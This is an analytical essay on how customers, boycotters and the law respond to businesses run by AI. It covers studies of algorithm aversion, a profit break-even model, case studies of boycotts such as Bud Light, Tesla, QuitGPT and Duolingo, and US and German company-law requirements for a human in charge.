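Customers who learn from a label or the news that an AI runs a shop may not stop buying there. Many people who tell a survey that they dislike the idea will keep going because the shop is cheap or close to home. The owner can afford to lose some customers if the savings on managers cover the lost sales.

### From dislike to buying

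*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from two decades of experiments in which 76,142 people responded to an AI or a human. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to the AI (d = −0.21). With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen person rating the human would give a better rating than a randomly chosen person rating the AI about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference.

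Results vary widely between studies. *Descriptive Statistics*, the full set of results behind the meta-analysis, puts the likely effect in a new study between −1.20, a strong aversion to AI, and 0.78, a strong preference for it. As Li and colleagues also found, people minded an AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28) more than one with limited autonomy (−0.05). But they were averse to AI only when the alternative was a human expert (−0.27), not when the human wasn't an expert (0.01). Customers may not see a shop manager as an expert the way they see a doctor, so they may not feel they lose much when an AI replaces one.

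Aversion has also shrunk over time, though by different amounts for what people think, feel and do.

| Period | Judgements, such as competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onwards | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the latest period, people judged AI to be about as competent as a human, but they were still a little less inclined to choose it. The behaviour column seems to include many stated intentions, because only 67 of the 440 effect sizes measured what people did. The newest studies date from 2023, so hardly any participants had used a capable AI agent.

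Zehnle and colleagues conclude that aversion shrinks as experiments become more realistic, but their individual comparisons support this only weakly. The effect was −0.14 in studies that measured real behaviour and −0.23 in the rest, and −0.16 where choices had real consequences for participants and −0.22 where they didn't. In field studies, which supplied only 21 effect sizes, it was slightly larger (−0.25, against −0.21 elsewhere). None of these differences is statistically significant.

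There is still good reason to discount the less realistic experiments. Alekseev and Strobel (2026) point out in *A taxonomy of AI experiments* that in many studies the AI is only a word in a written scenario. Participants never deal with an AI, and their choices have no consequences. They can tick "human" without the higher prices or longer trips that customers may face when they leave a real shop.

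Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, combined 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of customers dealing with a robot, chatbot or algorithm in place of an employee. They report correlations (r), where 0 means no difference between machine and human and −0.1 is a small disadvantage for the machine. Customers' intentions towards the firm, such as planning to buy from it, were somewhat worse with a machine (−0.120), but their actual behaviour towards it was almost the same (−0.014).

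Gelbrich and colleagues take this to mean that customers are sceptical of machines but buy from them anyway. They may be right, but the behaviour figure is based on just 24 effect sizes, and its margin of error runs from about −0.12 to 0.09, so real purchases could fall by as much as the intentions suggest. *AI aversion or appreciation?* found the opposite gap, with people's attitudes to AI more favourable than their behaviour.

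Together, the experiments suggest that a typical firm loses a small share of its sales when an AI serves its customers, but the loss in a particular case could be very different. They provide less evidence about AI managers, because most participants dealt with the AI directly.

### Why use can rise while approval falls

Experiments in which aversion fades seem to conflict with American surveys in which anger about AI has grown along with its use. Attitudes have also worsened as use has grown elsewhere. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports a poll of 9,000 people in eight countries, run by the polling company Ipsos for the music streaming service Deezer. The share who had used AI at least a few times rose by 12 points in a year to 84%, and nearly half now used it every week. Only 17% said they trusted it, down two points from the year before. Among Americans, the share who thought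 AI was a valuable tool for musicians fell from 54% to 37%.

The experiments and the surveys differ partly because they measure different things. An experiment usually tests one service, with a human alternative beside it. Opinion surveys cover what people think AI will do to jobs, artists or society. A woman who expects AI to put accountants out of work may still use a chatbot for her tax return, because doing it by hand would take her an evening and wouldn't save anyone's job. She might also buy from an AI-run shop and still vote to ban such shops, because a law would change what everyone does, while her own purchases change almost nothing.

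The pooled experiments stop in 2023, and some of the hostility in the surveys is more recent, so new experiments might find more aversion. Some people also use AI without realising it, and their purchases count as use even though they never decided to accept it.

### Music, stock photographs and drive-throughs

In music, that last group can be large. In the Deezer poll, 74% of people who stream music thought their playlists contained no music made entirely by AI. But when Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% had at least one such track. The two figures describe different people, and a single track among thousands was enough to count. Deezer also sells software that detects AI music, so it benefits if people think listeners need help. Still, the gap is wide, and in a blind test for Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people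 failed to tell AI songs from a human one.

Supply of AI music has grown much faster than listening. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams. In 2025, up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, meaning somebody faked the plays to collect royalties. If fraud is still that common, real plays of AI tracks make up less than half a percent of all streams on the service.

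This doesn't show that listeners are turning AI music down, because most subscribers never come across it. Deezer removes the tracks it detects from its recommendations and editorial playlists. A better test will be the switch Deezer plans to introduce by the end of 2026, which will hide AI music from search results. In its latest poll, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter such music out. The share who turn the switch on will show how many care enough to avoid AI music when doing so takes very little effort.

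A product can do well with a minority of enthusiasts even when most of the public dislikes its category. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes a survey by the research company Luminate in which net interest in AI music fell from −13% to −20% between May and November 2025. Yet Xania Monet and Breaking Rust, two acts openly made with AI, reached the Billboard charts. A small AI-run business might survive the same way, but a supermarket that needs most of the households in a town could not.

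The best evidence on purchases comes from a large website that sells stock images. In December 2022 it began to accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared the parts of the site that allowed AI images with parts where legal concerns kept them out. The sample covered 3.2 million images from 62,000 producers (Waikar, 2025, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*). Every image had the same fixed price, so buyers weren't choosing AI to save money. Total sales rose by 39%, while sales of images made without AI fell.

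Here people bought on a large scale despite the label. Part of the increase probably came from greater choice, since the number of new images rose by 78%. The buyers were mostly businesses, bloggers and journalists who needed a picture to go with a text. They are more like the customers of an AI-run firm that serves other businesses than like someone choosing a birthday present. The Kickstarter backers who gave less to projects that disclosed AI were often supporting a person whose idea they liked, which may be why they reacted so differently.

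Most evidence on customer service comes from what people say. Hong (2026), in *Fast-food execs keep pushing for more AI systems*, cites research by the advisory firm Metrigy in which about 80% of consumers preferred a human to take their order. Companies believed that roughly 40% of consumers preferred AI agents, but the true figure was about 22%. McDonald's and Wendy's are nevertheless adding AI to their drive-throughs. Both chains can see their own sales, and would presumably stop if they lost many customers. But companies that misjudge their customers this badly may also be slow to notice a small loss, and neither the 80% nor the 22% measures how many people took their business elsewhere.

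Surveys by companies that sell AI need particular care. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reports a poll of 1,001 Americans for Parloa, which makes AI agents for customer service. More than half admitted trying to get around a chatbot, and more than half would give an automated system no longer than three minutes. Their most common complaint, that the bot doesn't understand them, is about poor performance, and 85% said they were likely to embrace one that solved their problem nine times out of ten. This suits Parloa, because it implies that existing chatbots are driving customers away and that a better one would keep them. Despite the headline, the poll recorded what people said they would do and did not measure whether they left.

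### The break-even calculation

Customers can leave because an AI runs a business only if they know about it. The loss is therefore a product of two shares:

customers lost = share who know × share of those who leave

If 40% of customers know and a quarter of those leave, the business loses 10% of its customers.

How much losing customers hurts a firm depends on its costs. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100, variable costs of 50, which rise and fall with sales, and fixed costs of 40, which don't. Its profit is 10. If an AI took over the management and fixed costs dropped to 15, profit would rise to 35 with the same customers.

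If a share L of the customers leaves, both revenue and variable costs shrink in proportion. The firm keeps 50 × (1 − L) after variable costs and still has to pay the 15:

profit = 50 × (1 − L) − 15

With the AI, the owner earns more than the old profit of 10 as long as L is below 50%, and the firm breaks even when L is 70%. Under human management, the same firm would break even after losing only 20% of its customers, because it would have to cover fixed costs of 40 from fewer sales.

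In the Facebook advertisements from 2019, dating advice from an algorithm drew 76% fewer clicks than dating advice from a human, and financial advice from an algorithm drew 11% fewer. As an illustration, the table uses these percentages as the share of informed customers who would leave.

| Case | Share who know | Share of those who leave | Customers lost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human management | – | – | 0% | 10 |
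| AI-run, finance | 100% | 11% | 11% | 29 |
| AI-run, dating | 100% | 76% | 76% | −3 |
| AI-run, dating, few know | 30% | 76% | 23% | 24 |

An AI-run finance firm would do far better than it did under human management, even if every customer knew that AI ran it. The dating firm would lose money if every customer knew, but if only 30% did, it would earn more than twice its old profit. It would do worse than under human management only if more than about 66% of its customers found out. The 30% is an assumption, but it is plausible given that three-quarters of people who stream music believe they have no AI tracks.

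The average effect from Zehnle and colleagues, −0.21, gives a less extreme estimate. If half of the people who visit a human-run shop buy something, an effect of that size would lower the share to about 41% by a standard conversion, a loss of 19% of buyers. The invented firm would then make a profit of about 26. An effect of −1.20, at the bottom of the likely range for a new study, would lower the share to about 10%. The firm would lose 80% of its buyers and close.

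### What would change the answer

The 76% is based on clicks rather than sales, and it is probably too high for a business with established customers. A person who scrolls past an advertisement loses nothing, but a customer who leaves has to find another seller and perhaps move an account. The figure could be about right for a new business, which has to win every customer. Clicks can also overstate interest in an AI, because some people click out of curiosity and never buy. Many visitors to Andon Market were curious but bought nothing.

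Customers who find out that AI runs a business may also be more likely than average to leave, because people who strongly oppose AI are more likely to read labels and follow news about who runs a shop. In the dating example, profit would still be 20 even if all of the 30% who knew left.

The size of the saving matters much more. The invented firm saves a quarter of its revenue, which might be realistic for an online company whose main cost is office staff. Few shops spend that much on managers, and an AI-run shop would still pay for rent, shelf-stackers and the AI itself. If fixed costs fell only from 40 to 35, the owner would be worse off after losing more than 10% of customers, and the firm would stop making a profit after losing 30%. In that case the finance firm, with its loss of 11%, would make slightly less than with human managers. Andon Market, which uses a costly AI model, has not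 yet shown any saving.

An AI-run business could also pass some of the saving on to its customers. If the invented firm cut its prices by 10%, its revenue from the same customers would be 90, and it would keep 40 after variable costs instead of 50. It could then lose only 37.5% of its customers before the owner did worse than under human management, and 62.5% before profit reached zero. But lower prices would persuade some people to stay. If half of the customers would have left at the old prices, the discount would pay for itself as long as fewer than 37.5% left at the new ones.

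Human-run rivals can save money with AI too. Suppose a rival keeps its human managers but gives them AI tools, and its fixed costs fall from 40 to 25. It would earn 25 without upsetting anyone who objects to an AI in charge. An owner choosing between the two would prefer the AI-run version only if it lost less than 20% of its customers. The finance firm would lose less than that, but the dating firm would lose slightly too many, even if only 30% of its customers knew about the AI. The AI-assisted business may be the better choice for many owners as long as human managers cost only a little more.

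Competition would further reduce the share of customers an AI-run business could lose and still break even. If AI-assisted firms cut their prices by 15%, their profit would return to its original level of 10. An AI-run firm that matched those prices would keep 35 after variable costs, and its break-even loss of customers would fall from 70% to 57%. Most of the savings that let the first AI-run businesses survive unpopularity would then go to customers through lower prices.

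The share of customers who leave also depends on whether they have an alternative. Someone who dislikes an AI-run café can go to one run by people. If AI ran nearly every café in town, or the only dating app that most single people used, leaving would mean going without. Fewer customers would leave, even if they disliked AI management just as much, so steady sales would be weak evidence that they accepted it.

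## When boycotts work

A customer who objects to an AI-run café and quietly goes elsewhere takes away only their own spending. An organised boycott can also turn the press, investors, staff and business partners against a company, so the company can suffer even if its sales don't fall. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) describes how these pressures reinforce each other. Press coverage damages the company's image and attracts more boycotters, investors sell shares because they expect trouble, and the falling share price gives journalists another story.

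Sales usually hold up after bad publicity. The University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026) describes research by Danye Wang and two colleagues, who tracked store visits and card payments at more than 500 firms from 2018 to 2020. After news reports of poor environmental or social conduct, the loss was often less than one store visit a day, and visits almost always returned to normal within six weeks. In many areas, new customers made up for those who left. Many of these news reports probably had no organised campaign behind them, so the figures mostly measure the effect of bad publicity alone.

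### Why people join, and why they stop

Klein, Smith and John (2004), in *Why we Boycott*, studied a boycott while it was happening. A European food company, which they give the pseudonym Bremmer, had announced that it would close two factories although it was profitable. In a telephone survey of 1,216 adults, 81% disapproved of the closures, but only 16% said they were boycotting the company. Another 17% were tempted to. The main brand from those factories lost 11% of its market share in the first two weeks after the announcement. Over the four months after activists called the boycott, the brand's share was about 4% below normal, and it took five months to come close to its old level.

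People were more likely to join if they thought the closures were seriously wrong, believed a boycott could make a difference, or felt better about themselves for taking part. Frequent buyers of the company's products were less likely to join because they had more to give up. Some people also stayed out because of arguments against boycotting, and the one they agreed with most was that a boycott would endanger the company's other jobs. Respondents may have chosen some of these reasons to justify what they were already doing.

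This boycott is a useful comparison for AI-run businesses because the grievance was job losses at a profitable company. An AI-run company with hardly any employees couldn't rely on shoppers' concern for its remaining staff, so it might face a somewhat larger boycott than Bremmer did, though most people who disapproved would probably keep buying.

People are also less willing to boycott a company when doing so costs them money. Hart, Thesmar and Zingales (2022), in *Private Sanctions*, asked a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary company that stayed in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Two-thirds were willing to boycott it, but only 43% were if it would cost them $500. The Bremmer survey suggests that far fewer would act on such answers. Cost could still deter boycotts of AI-run shops, which may be cheaper than their rivals. A household that spends $100 a week on groceries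 would save $520 a year at an AI-run supermarket charging 10% less, so boycotting it would cost slightly more than the $500 in the survey.

Lasarov, Hoffmann and Orth (2021), in *Vanishing Boycott Impetus*, studied why people drop out of boycotts. In their account, people join because they are angry and want to express it, but as the anger cools they care more about whether the boycott is working and how inconvenient the alternatives are. A campaign against an AI-run shop would therefore need an early success or a good alternative nearby to last beyond the first few weeks.

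### When companies give way

Brayden King, a sociologist at Northwestern University, studied 133 American boycotts from 1990 to 2005, aimed at 177 companies. About a quarter won a concession, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). That rate is probably too high for boycotts in general, because King included only those that at least one of five major newspapers covered.

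King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention. Attention had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. In the 2011 paper, King also found that companies' share prices around the announcement of a boycott were on average 0.46% lower than investors would otherwise have expected. A fall in the share price made a concession more likely, but this effect almost disappeared once King took media coverage into account.

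After an average amount of earlier coverage, another day of reporting was associated with a 0.37% rise in the share price. The effect became negative only as articles accumulated. A company can therefore withstand a short burst of bad press, but a long one is more dangerous. According to the Kellogg School summary, the price dropped by about 0.7% for each day of national coverage, which overstates the result.

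Disney gave in to a boycott even though its sales stayed strong. In 1997 the National Hispanic Media Coalition, a large advocacy group, accused the company of hiring too few Latino executives. Newspapers kept covering the dispute, and Disney's share price fell 3.48% below its expected level. The company eventually announced that it would promote eight Latinos to senior positions.

Campaigners can attract some of this coverage themselves. In King's data, boycotts by large organisations received over ten times as much further coverage as those by informal groups, and a celebrity's support roughly quadrupled it. Target companies near the top of Fortune magazine's list of the most admired also received 4.4 times as much coverage as those not on the list. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King says that media attention predicts success better than the number of people who sign a petition.

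### Bud Light, Tesla and Target

A few boycotts have cut sales sharply. In April 2023 conservatives called for a boycott of Bud Light after the beer brand worked with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, on a social media post. Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2024), in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*, used purchase records from 150,000 households to measure the effect. Bud Light's sales were about 28% lower over the next three months than in the same months of earlier years, and 32% lower at the end of 2023.

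Bud Light was easy to give up because other light beers cost about the same and taste much like it. People who drank beer socially were more likely to stop buying Bud Light than those who drank in private, perhaps because friends could see what they ordered. At first, sales fell more in Republican counties (32%) than in Democratic ones (22%), but the gap later narrowed. Liaukonyte and colleagues think it narrowed because shops and distributors gave the beer less shelf space. If so, the boycott eventually affected sales to people who had never joined it.

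Tesla's losses may have been even larger. Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025), in *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, compared car registrations in more and less Democratic counties before and after Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, bought Twitter in October 2022. They estimate that Musk's political activities reduced Tesla's US sales by 1 million to 1.26 million cars by April 2025, or 40% to 45% of what it would otherwise have sold. Many of the lost buyers chose other electric or hybrid cars.

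Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025) reports that industry analysts were sceptical and that Tesla's US sales peaked at around 671,000 in 2023. The estimate depends on how sales in Democratic counties would have changed without Musk's politics. Tesla had been growing fastest there, and some slowdown was likely once the keenest buyers had their cars. Gillingham and colleagues partly address this by comparing Tesla with other electric and hybrid cars. Most of the loss came before organised protests against Tesla began in 2025, so it is better evidence about buyers avoiding a company than about boycotts.

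The evidence on the American retailer Target is weaker. Campaigners called for boycotts after the company cut back its diversity programmes in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that visits to its stores in March were 6.5% lower than a year earlier, compared with 3.8% lower at Walmart, which had also scaled back its diversity efforts. Easter shopping came in March in 2024 but in April in 2025, which probably reduced that month's visits to both chains, so the difference of 2.7 percentage points is a better guide to Target's own troubles than the 6.5%. In June, Fortune (2025) reported a 2.4% fall in transactions, which Target's chief executive blamed partly on the reaction to the diversity changes and partly on weak consumer confidence and tariffs.

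The pastor Jamal Bryant, who led the largest campaign, said it singled out Target because Black customers had embraced the chain, nicknaming it "Tarjay", and its retreat felt like a betrayal, according to TheGrio's *Dr. Jamal Bryant announces end to his nationwide Target boycott* (2026). The campaign ended in March 2026 with 300,000 people registered, according to ChurchLeaders' *Pastor Jamal Bryant Declares End of ‘Target Fast’ After Nearly 400 Days*. Its leaders pointed to Target's promise to complete a $2 billion investment in Black-owned businesses, according to Axios' *Boycott over Target's diversity pullback ends, activists say* (2026). But Target had made that commitment in 2021, and Bryant's spokesperson told USA Today that there were "no new commitments, no reversals", according to BIN News' *Target Faced Two DEI Boycotts* (2026).

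| | Bud Light | Tesla | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible target | One famous beer | One carmaker with a famous chief executive | One national chain |
| Easy substitute | Near-identical beers | Other electric and hybrid cars | Other large retailers |
| Group identity | Conservatives | Democrats | Black customers and supporters of diversity programmes |
| News coverage | Months | Years | About a year |
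| Effect | Sales down 28% in three months | Sales 40–45% below the estimate without Musk's politics | Transactions down 2.4% in one quarter, from all causes |

Even a company that meets most of these conditions can escape lasting harm if other people support it. In 2020 the chief executive of Goya Foods, which sells mainly to Latino customers, praised President Trump, and opponents called for a boycott. Trump's supporters responded by buying more Goya products, whereas no similar group supported Bud Light. Goya's sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties within two weeks, but the increase had disappeared after the third week, according to Axios' *The staying power of the Bud Light boycott* (2023). Liaukonyte told WPSU (2023) that the boycott had more effect on Goya's beans than on its adobo seasoning, which is harder to replace.

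### QuitGPT and Duolingo

The best-known boycott of an AI product was about politics rather than AI management. In early 2026 the QuitGPT campaign urged people to stop using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. It objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political fund supporting Trump, and that US immigration authorities were using OpenAI's technology. The campaign grew quickly after 28 February, when OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of War.

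By 5 March the QuitGPT campaign claimed that more than 1.5 million people had pledged to delete ChatGPT, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026). But Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* explains that this count included people who had only shared a message or registered on the campaign's website. Even if all 1.5 million had left, ChatGPT would have lost about one in 600 of its 900 million weekly users.

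Independent measurements show a sharp reaction, though they don't show how many people cancelled a paid subscription. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from the data company Sensor Tower showing that US users uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Daily use in the US fell by 13% that day, but it was a Saturday, when many people don't work. By Sunday, use was only 2% lower than a week earlier, and on Monday it rose by 3% worldwide.

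The anger had faded somewhat by April. Removals of the ChatGPT app were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026). Some of the increase is due to growth, because ChatGPT had more users than in 2025.

QuitGPT had one famous target, and users could switch to a free substitute. On 2 March Anthropic's chatbot Claude overtook ChatGPT in daily US downloads for the first time, helped by publicity about Anthropic's refusal of a similar deal. Many people who left ChatGPT were apparently content to use another company's AI, so the campaign is poor evidence that customers would boycott a business because an AI runs it.

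The reaction to Duolingo, a language-learning app, is more relevant to AI-run businesses. In April 2025 its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, published a memo declaring the company "AI-first". Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do, and teams would get new staff only if they couldn't automate more of their work. Users protested on social media, and some posted that they had deleted the app. Duolingo was only AI-assisted, but the complaint about lost jobs would apply even more strongly to an AI-run business.

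Duolingo kept growing after the memo. In the second quarter of 2025 it had about 48 million daily users, 40% more than a year earlier, and its revenue was up 41%. But daily users had grown by 49% in the previous quarter, and von Ahn told investors that the backlash had held growth to the low end of the company's forecast. User growth slowed further to 36% in the third quarter, while revenue again rose by 41%. Some slowdown was to be expected in a company of that size. The memo may have put off some new users, but it did not cause a mass departure.

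Duolingo was a visible target, but nobody led a lasting campaign against it, and its critics shared no strong group identity. The app's most committed users would also have lost their long streaks of daily practice by leaving.

### Which AI-run businesses a boycott could reach

A national supermarket chain that dismissed its managers and put an AI in charge would be especially vulnerable to a boycott. Shoppers know its name and can usually find a rival nearby. The dismissed managers could tell their stories on television, and loyal customers might feel betrayed, as Target's did. A new company run by an AI from the start would have no former managers and no old promises to break.

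Opponents of AI management would find it harder to draw on a shared identity, because they don't all belong to one church, party or profession. A trade union could organise some of them. Political parties could too, now that Republicans in the Rutgers survey have more confidence in AI than Democrats do. But a boycott by one party's supporters might lead the other party's supporters to buy more, as happened with Goya.

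The more AI management saves a firm, the less a successful boycott would hurt it. Under the earlier break-even calculation, a loss of customers as large as Bud Light's would leave the invented firm with almost no profit if AI management saved it 5% of revenue, but with more than twice its old profit if it saved 25%.

Small businesses are much harder to boycott effectively. In one of King's examples, a grassroots gay rights group targeted the toy manufacturer Ertl after an Ertl designer insulted people with HIV. Newspapers soon lost interest, and the share price appeared unaffected. If AI ran 5,000 small online shops, campaigners would struggle to make any one of them newsworthy. If they closed one, its customers might buy from another. Unless the shops were labeled as AI-run, shoppers wouldn't know which ones to avoid.

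King found that share prices reacted worse at companies with more employees. An AI-run company might serve millions of customers with a very small staff, and it is unclear whether having so few employees would protect it. King argues that the public notices large companies more, which suggests that a famous AI-run brand would be exposed however few people it employed. If the company were not listed on a stock market, though, campaigners would have no public share price to push down.

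AI-run companies that sell to other businesses are the best protected from boycotts. To hurt a supplier they have never heard of, consumers would have to boycott a company they buy from, which Lasarov and colleagues call an indirect boycott. This might work against a supermarket that used an AI-run recruitment agency with a bad reputation, but few shoppers would change supermarkets because an AI-run firm handled the store's invoices.

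Timing also matters because boycotts depend on news coverage. The first large retailer to hand its management to an AI would get heavy coverage, but the twentieth might get very little unless it had also done something else that made people angry.

### Landlords, payment companies and workers

Campaigners who can't damage thousands of small shops one at a time could pressure the companies those shops all depend on. Andon Market needs a landlord, a payment service and an AI supplier, and an online shop may also need a marketplace to sell through. There are many landlords, and a lease normally protects a tenant who pays and obeys the law. Payment companies are a more promising target because there are few of them and a shop can hardly trade without one.

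Payment companies have already restricted lawful trade under pressure. After a campaign by the Australian group Collective Shout, payment companies raised concerns, and in July 2025 the online game stores Steam and Itch.io removed or hid many adult games. But payment companies had long treated sexual content as a risk to their reputation, and they have little reason to see the same risk in an AI that sells candles. An online marketplace could in principle ban AI-run sellers more easily, but it would have to identify them.

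AI suppliers earn money from every decision their models make for an AI-run business, but the QuitGPT campaign showed that users will leave a supplier over what it agrees to do for a customer. A supplier with a popular chatbot might drop one notorious shop to protect its reputation. The shop could then switch to a rival's model, so campaigners would have to persuade several suppliers at once.

Workers could refuse to work for AI-run businesses. Only 15% of Americans told Quinnipiac they would be willing to work for an AI boss, which might be enough to staff a few shops but probably not a national chain. Staff have the most power before an AI takes over, when a strike can still close the business. A company that started without employees has no one to strike, although drivers could refuse to deliver its goods.

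Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, argue that mass job losses could unite labour movements around the world against AI. They want the resulting anger to lead to a ban on research into advanced AI, and they accept that letting workers suffer for this is ethically dubious. The losses would have to be fast, because they expect many workers to blame themselves for not learning new skills if jobs disappear gradually. Small AI-run shops that slowly took trade from their neighbours would therefore be unlikely to provoke such a movement, but several large employers replacing their managers with AI in the same year might.

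### Could moral stigma do more than a boycott?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in May 2023 that public disgust could slow AI without an organised boycott or a new law. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and violence involving AI to make people see the technology as evil. The stigma would spread to everyone connected with it. Talented people would choose other careers, investors would put their money elsewhere, and landlords, banks and lawyers would refuse AI companies as some already refuse pornographers or cannabis shops. New laws would become easier to pass once most people shared this view.

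Miller was writing about research into human-level AI, but the argument about suppliers could apply equally to an AI-run shop. It would also give payment companies a reason to turn such shops away, which they now lack. Nearly three years after Miller's prediction, however, 900 million people were using ChatGPT every week. People can use a product and still think its makers are doing wrong, but they find it hard to treat a technology as shameful when most of their friends and colleagues use it.

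*Why not just boycott LLMs?*, an online post from ChatGPT's early days, suggested that people worried about AI should avoid chatbots as vegans avoid meat. One commenter replied that vegans can eat well and still do almost any job, while people who give up AI may fall behind colleagues who use it. The commenter also argued that people can easily use AI in secret, and guessed that at most 1% to 10% of a population would keep to a boycott. Another predicted that those who did would lose influence and so weaken their cause.

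The first objection is weaker for customers of AI-run businesses, at least while they can still buy from human-run ones. Instead, owners who kept human managers would be at a disadvantage if competitors with AI managers could charge less.

The second, stronger objection is that a human front can conceal an AI manager, so a landlord who would never rent to an AI-run business might already have one as a tenant. Stigma could lead owners to hide their AI managers rather than replace them with people. Hiding them would make exposure more damaging, because campaigners could accuse the owner of deceiving everyone the business dealt with.

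## Whether the law already requires a human in charge

In the United States and the European Union, software can't rent or own property, employ anyone or be sued in its own name. An AI-run business that obeys the law must therefore act through a legal person, which is either a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can hold property and owe money. A landlord who unknowingly rents to an AI-run business, for example, has signed a lease with a company or its owner.

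Once the company exists, its software can make binding contracts without human review, under a uniform law that nearly every US state has adopted. When Luna orders 1,000 toilet seat covers, the company behind the shop has to pay for them. The law still requires a human at certain points, usually to sign something or answer for it, and much less often to make the decision.

### Where a human has to sign or answer

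Whether the law requires a human in charge depends first on the type of company. Delaware law matters most in the United States because nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). A Delaware corporation needs at least one director, and every director must be human. A limited liability company (LLC), the usual form for a small American business, needs no board. Its owners, called members, can run it themselves or appoint a manager, which can be another company. The nearest German equivalent, the GmbH, is stricter.

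| | Delaware LLC | German GmbH |
|---|---|---|
| Formation | Somebody signs a short certificate, which need not name the owners | A notary certifies the articles, and the owners commit at least €25,000 |
| Owners | At least one, human or company | At least one, human or company |
| Management | No human required | At least one managing director, who must be human |
| Manager's duties | The owners' agreement can remove most of them, but not the duty of good faith | The director must take the care of a prudent businessperson, and is personally liable to the company for failing to |
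| Insolvency | No general duty to file | The director must file within three weeks of the company being unable to pay its debts, and commits a crime by failing to |

German law also deals with directors who are only a front for someone else. If shareholders deliberately let someone who couldn't lawfully be a managing director run the business, they are liable to the company for the damage that person causes. Legislators wrote this rule with people in mind, and a court would have to decide whether it covers software.

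A new company then needs a bank account. US banks must identify a living person with significant responsibility for controlling or managing the company, along with anybody who owns at least 25% of it. A human front who can overrule the AI probably fits the first description, even if they never do. Landlords usually accept a company as a tenant, but they often ask a new company's owner to guarantee the rent personally.

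The employer must also be a legal person. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna called itself the shop's owner and said unionised staff would bargain with it. They would in fact bargain with Andon Labs, which owns the shop and employs them. Someone acting for a US employer must inspect each new worker's identity documents and sign a form under penalty of perjury.

EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them, which can include being turned down for a job. Under regulators' guidance, token approval doesn't count as human involvement, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. A human front who approved Luna's rejections without reading them would not meet this standard.

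Licensing rules vary by trade. A candle shop needs little more than tax registration and local permits, while a pharmacy generally needs a named pharmacist who is responsible for it. If a customer sues, the company is the defendant, and in most US courts it must hire a lawyer because it can't represent itself.

A small AI-run shop can meet nearly all these requirements with one person who signs forms and answers letters. In the United States, that person does not have to choose the stock, set the prices or decide whom to hire.

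### A company with no human members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law could let software control a company with no human members. A person would form an LLC as its only member and adopt an operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, requiring the LLC to do whatever the software decides. The person would then leave the company without naming a successor. The company would still exist and its agreement would still bind it to follow the software, so the AI would control a legal person without becoming one itself.

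The last step is the most doubtful because, under the model law that many states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern replies that the founder could remove this rule in advance through the operating agreement, since the model law doesn't list it among the rules an agreement cannot change. If that failed, the founder could set up two LLCs that owned each other, so that each would always have a member even though no human was a member of either.

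A judge might well refuse to read the law this way. An operating agreement is supposed to be a contract made by members, and a company without members has nobody to enforce or amend it. Legislators who let owners adjust the rules for convenience probably didn't mean to let them abolish ownership. State laws also differ, and a bank would still ask for a living person. In 2018, the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki accepted that the method would work but objected that criminals would gain most from it.

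*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) takes a position close to Bayern's. John Nay runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They cite a 2023 essay, co-written by Nay, that found no clear legal obstacle in several states to an AI agent running a company with no human in charge. Finding no clear obstacle is weaker than showing that the law permits such a company, and an investor or supplier might not want to rely on that finding.

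Most AI-run businesses don't need Bayern's method. An owner who wants an AI to run a shop can keep owning the LLC, collect the profit and do what the software recommends. The main effect of removing the last human is that customers, workers and courts lose someone they could hold responsible.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez want Delaware to create a new legal form, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), and test it for 30 months under state supervision. Nay has a commercial interest in the scheme because Norm Ai leads the partnership developing it. The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would make an AI agent the company's legal manager, so no human would have to pretend to manage it.

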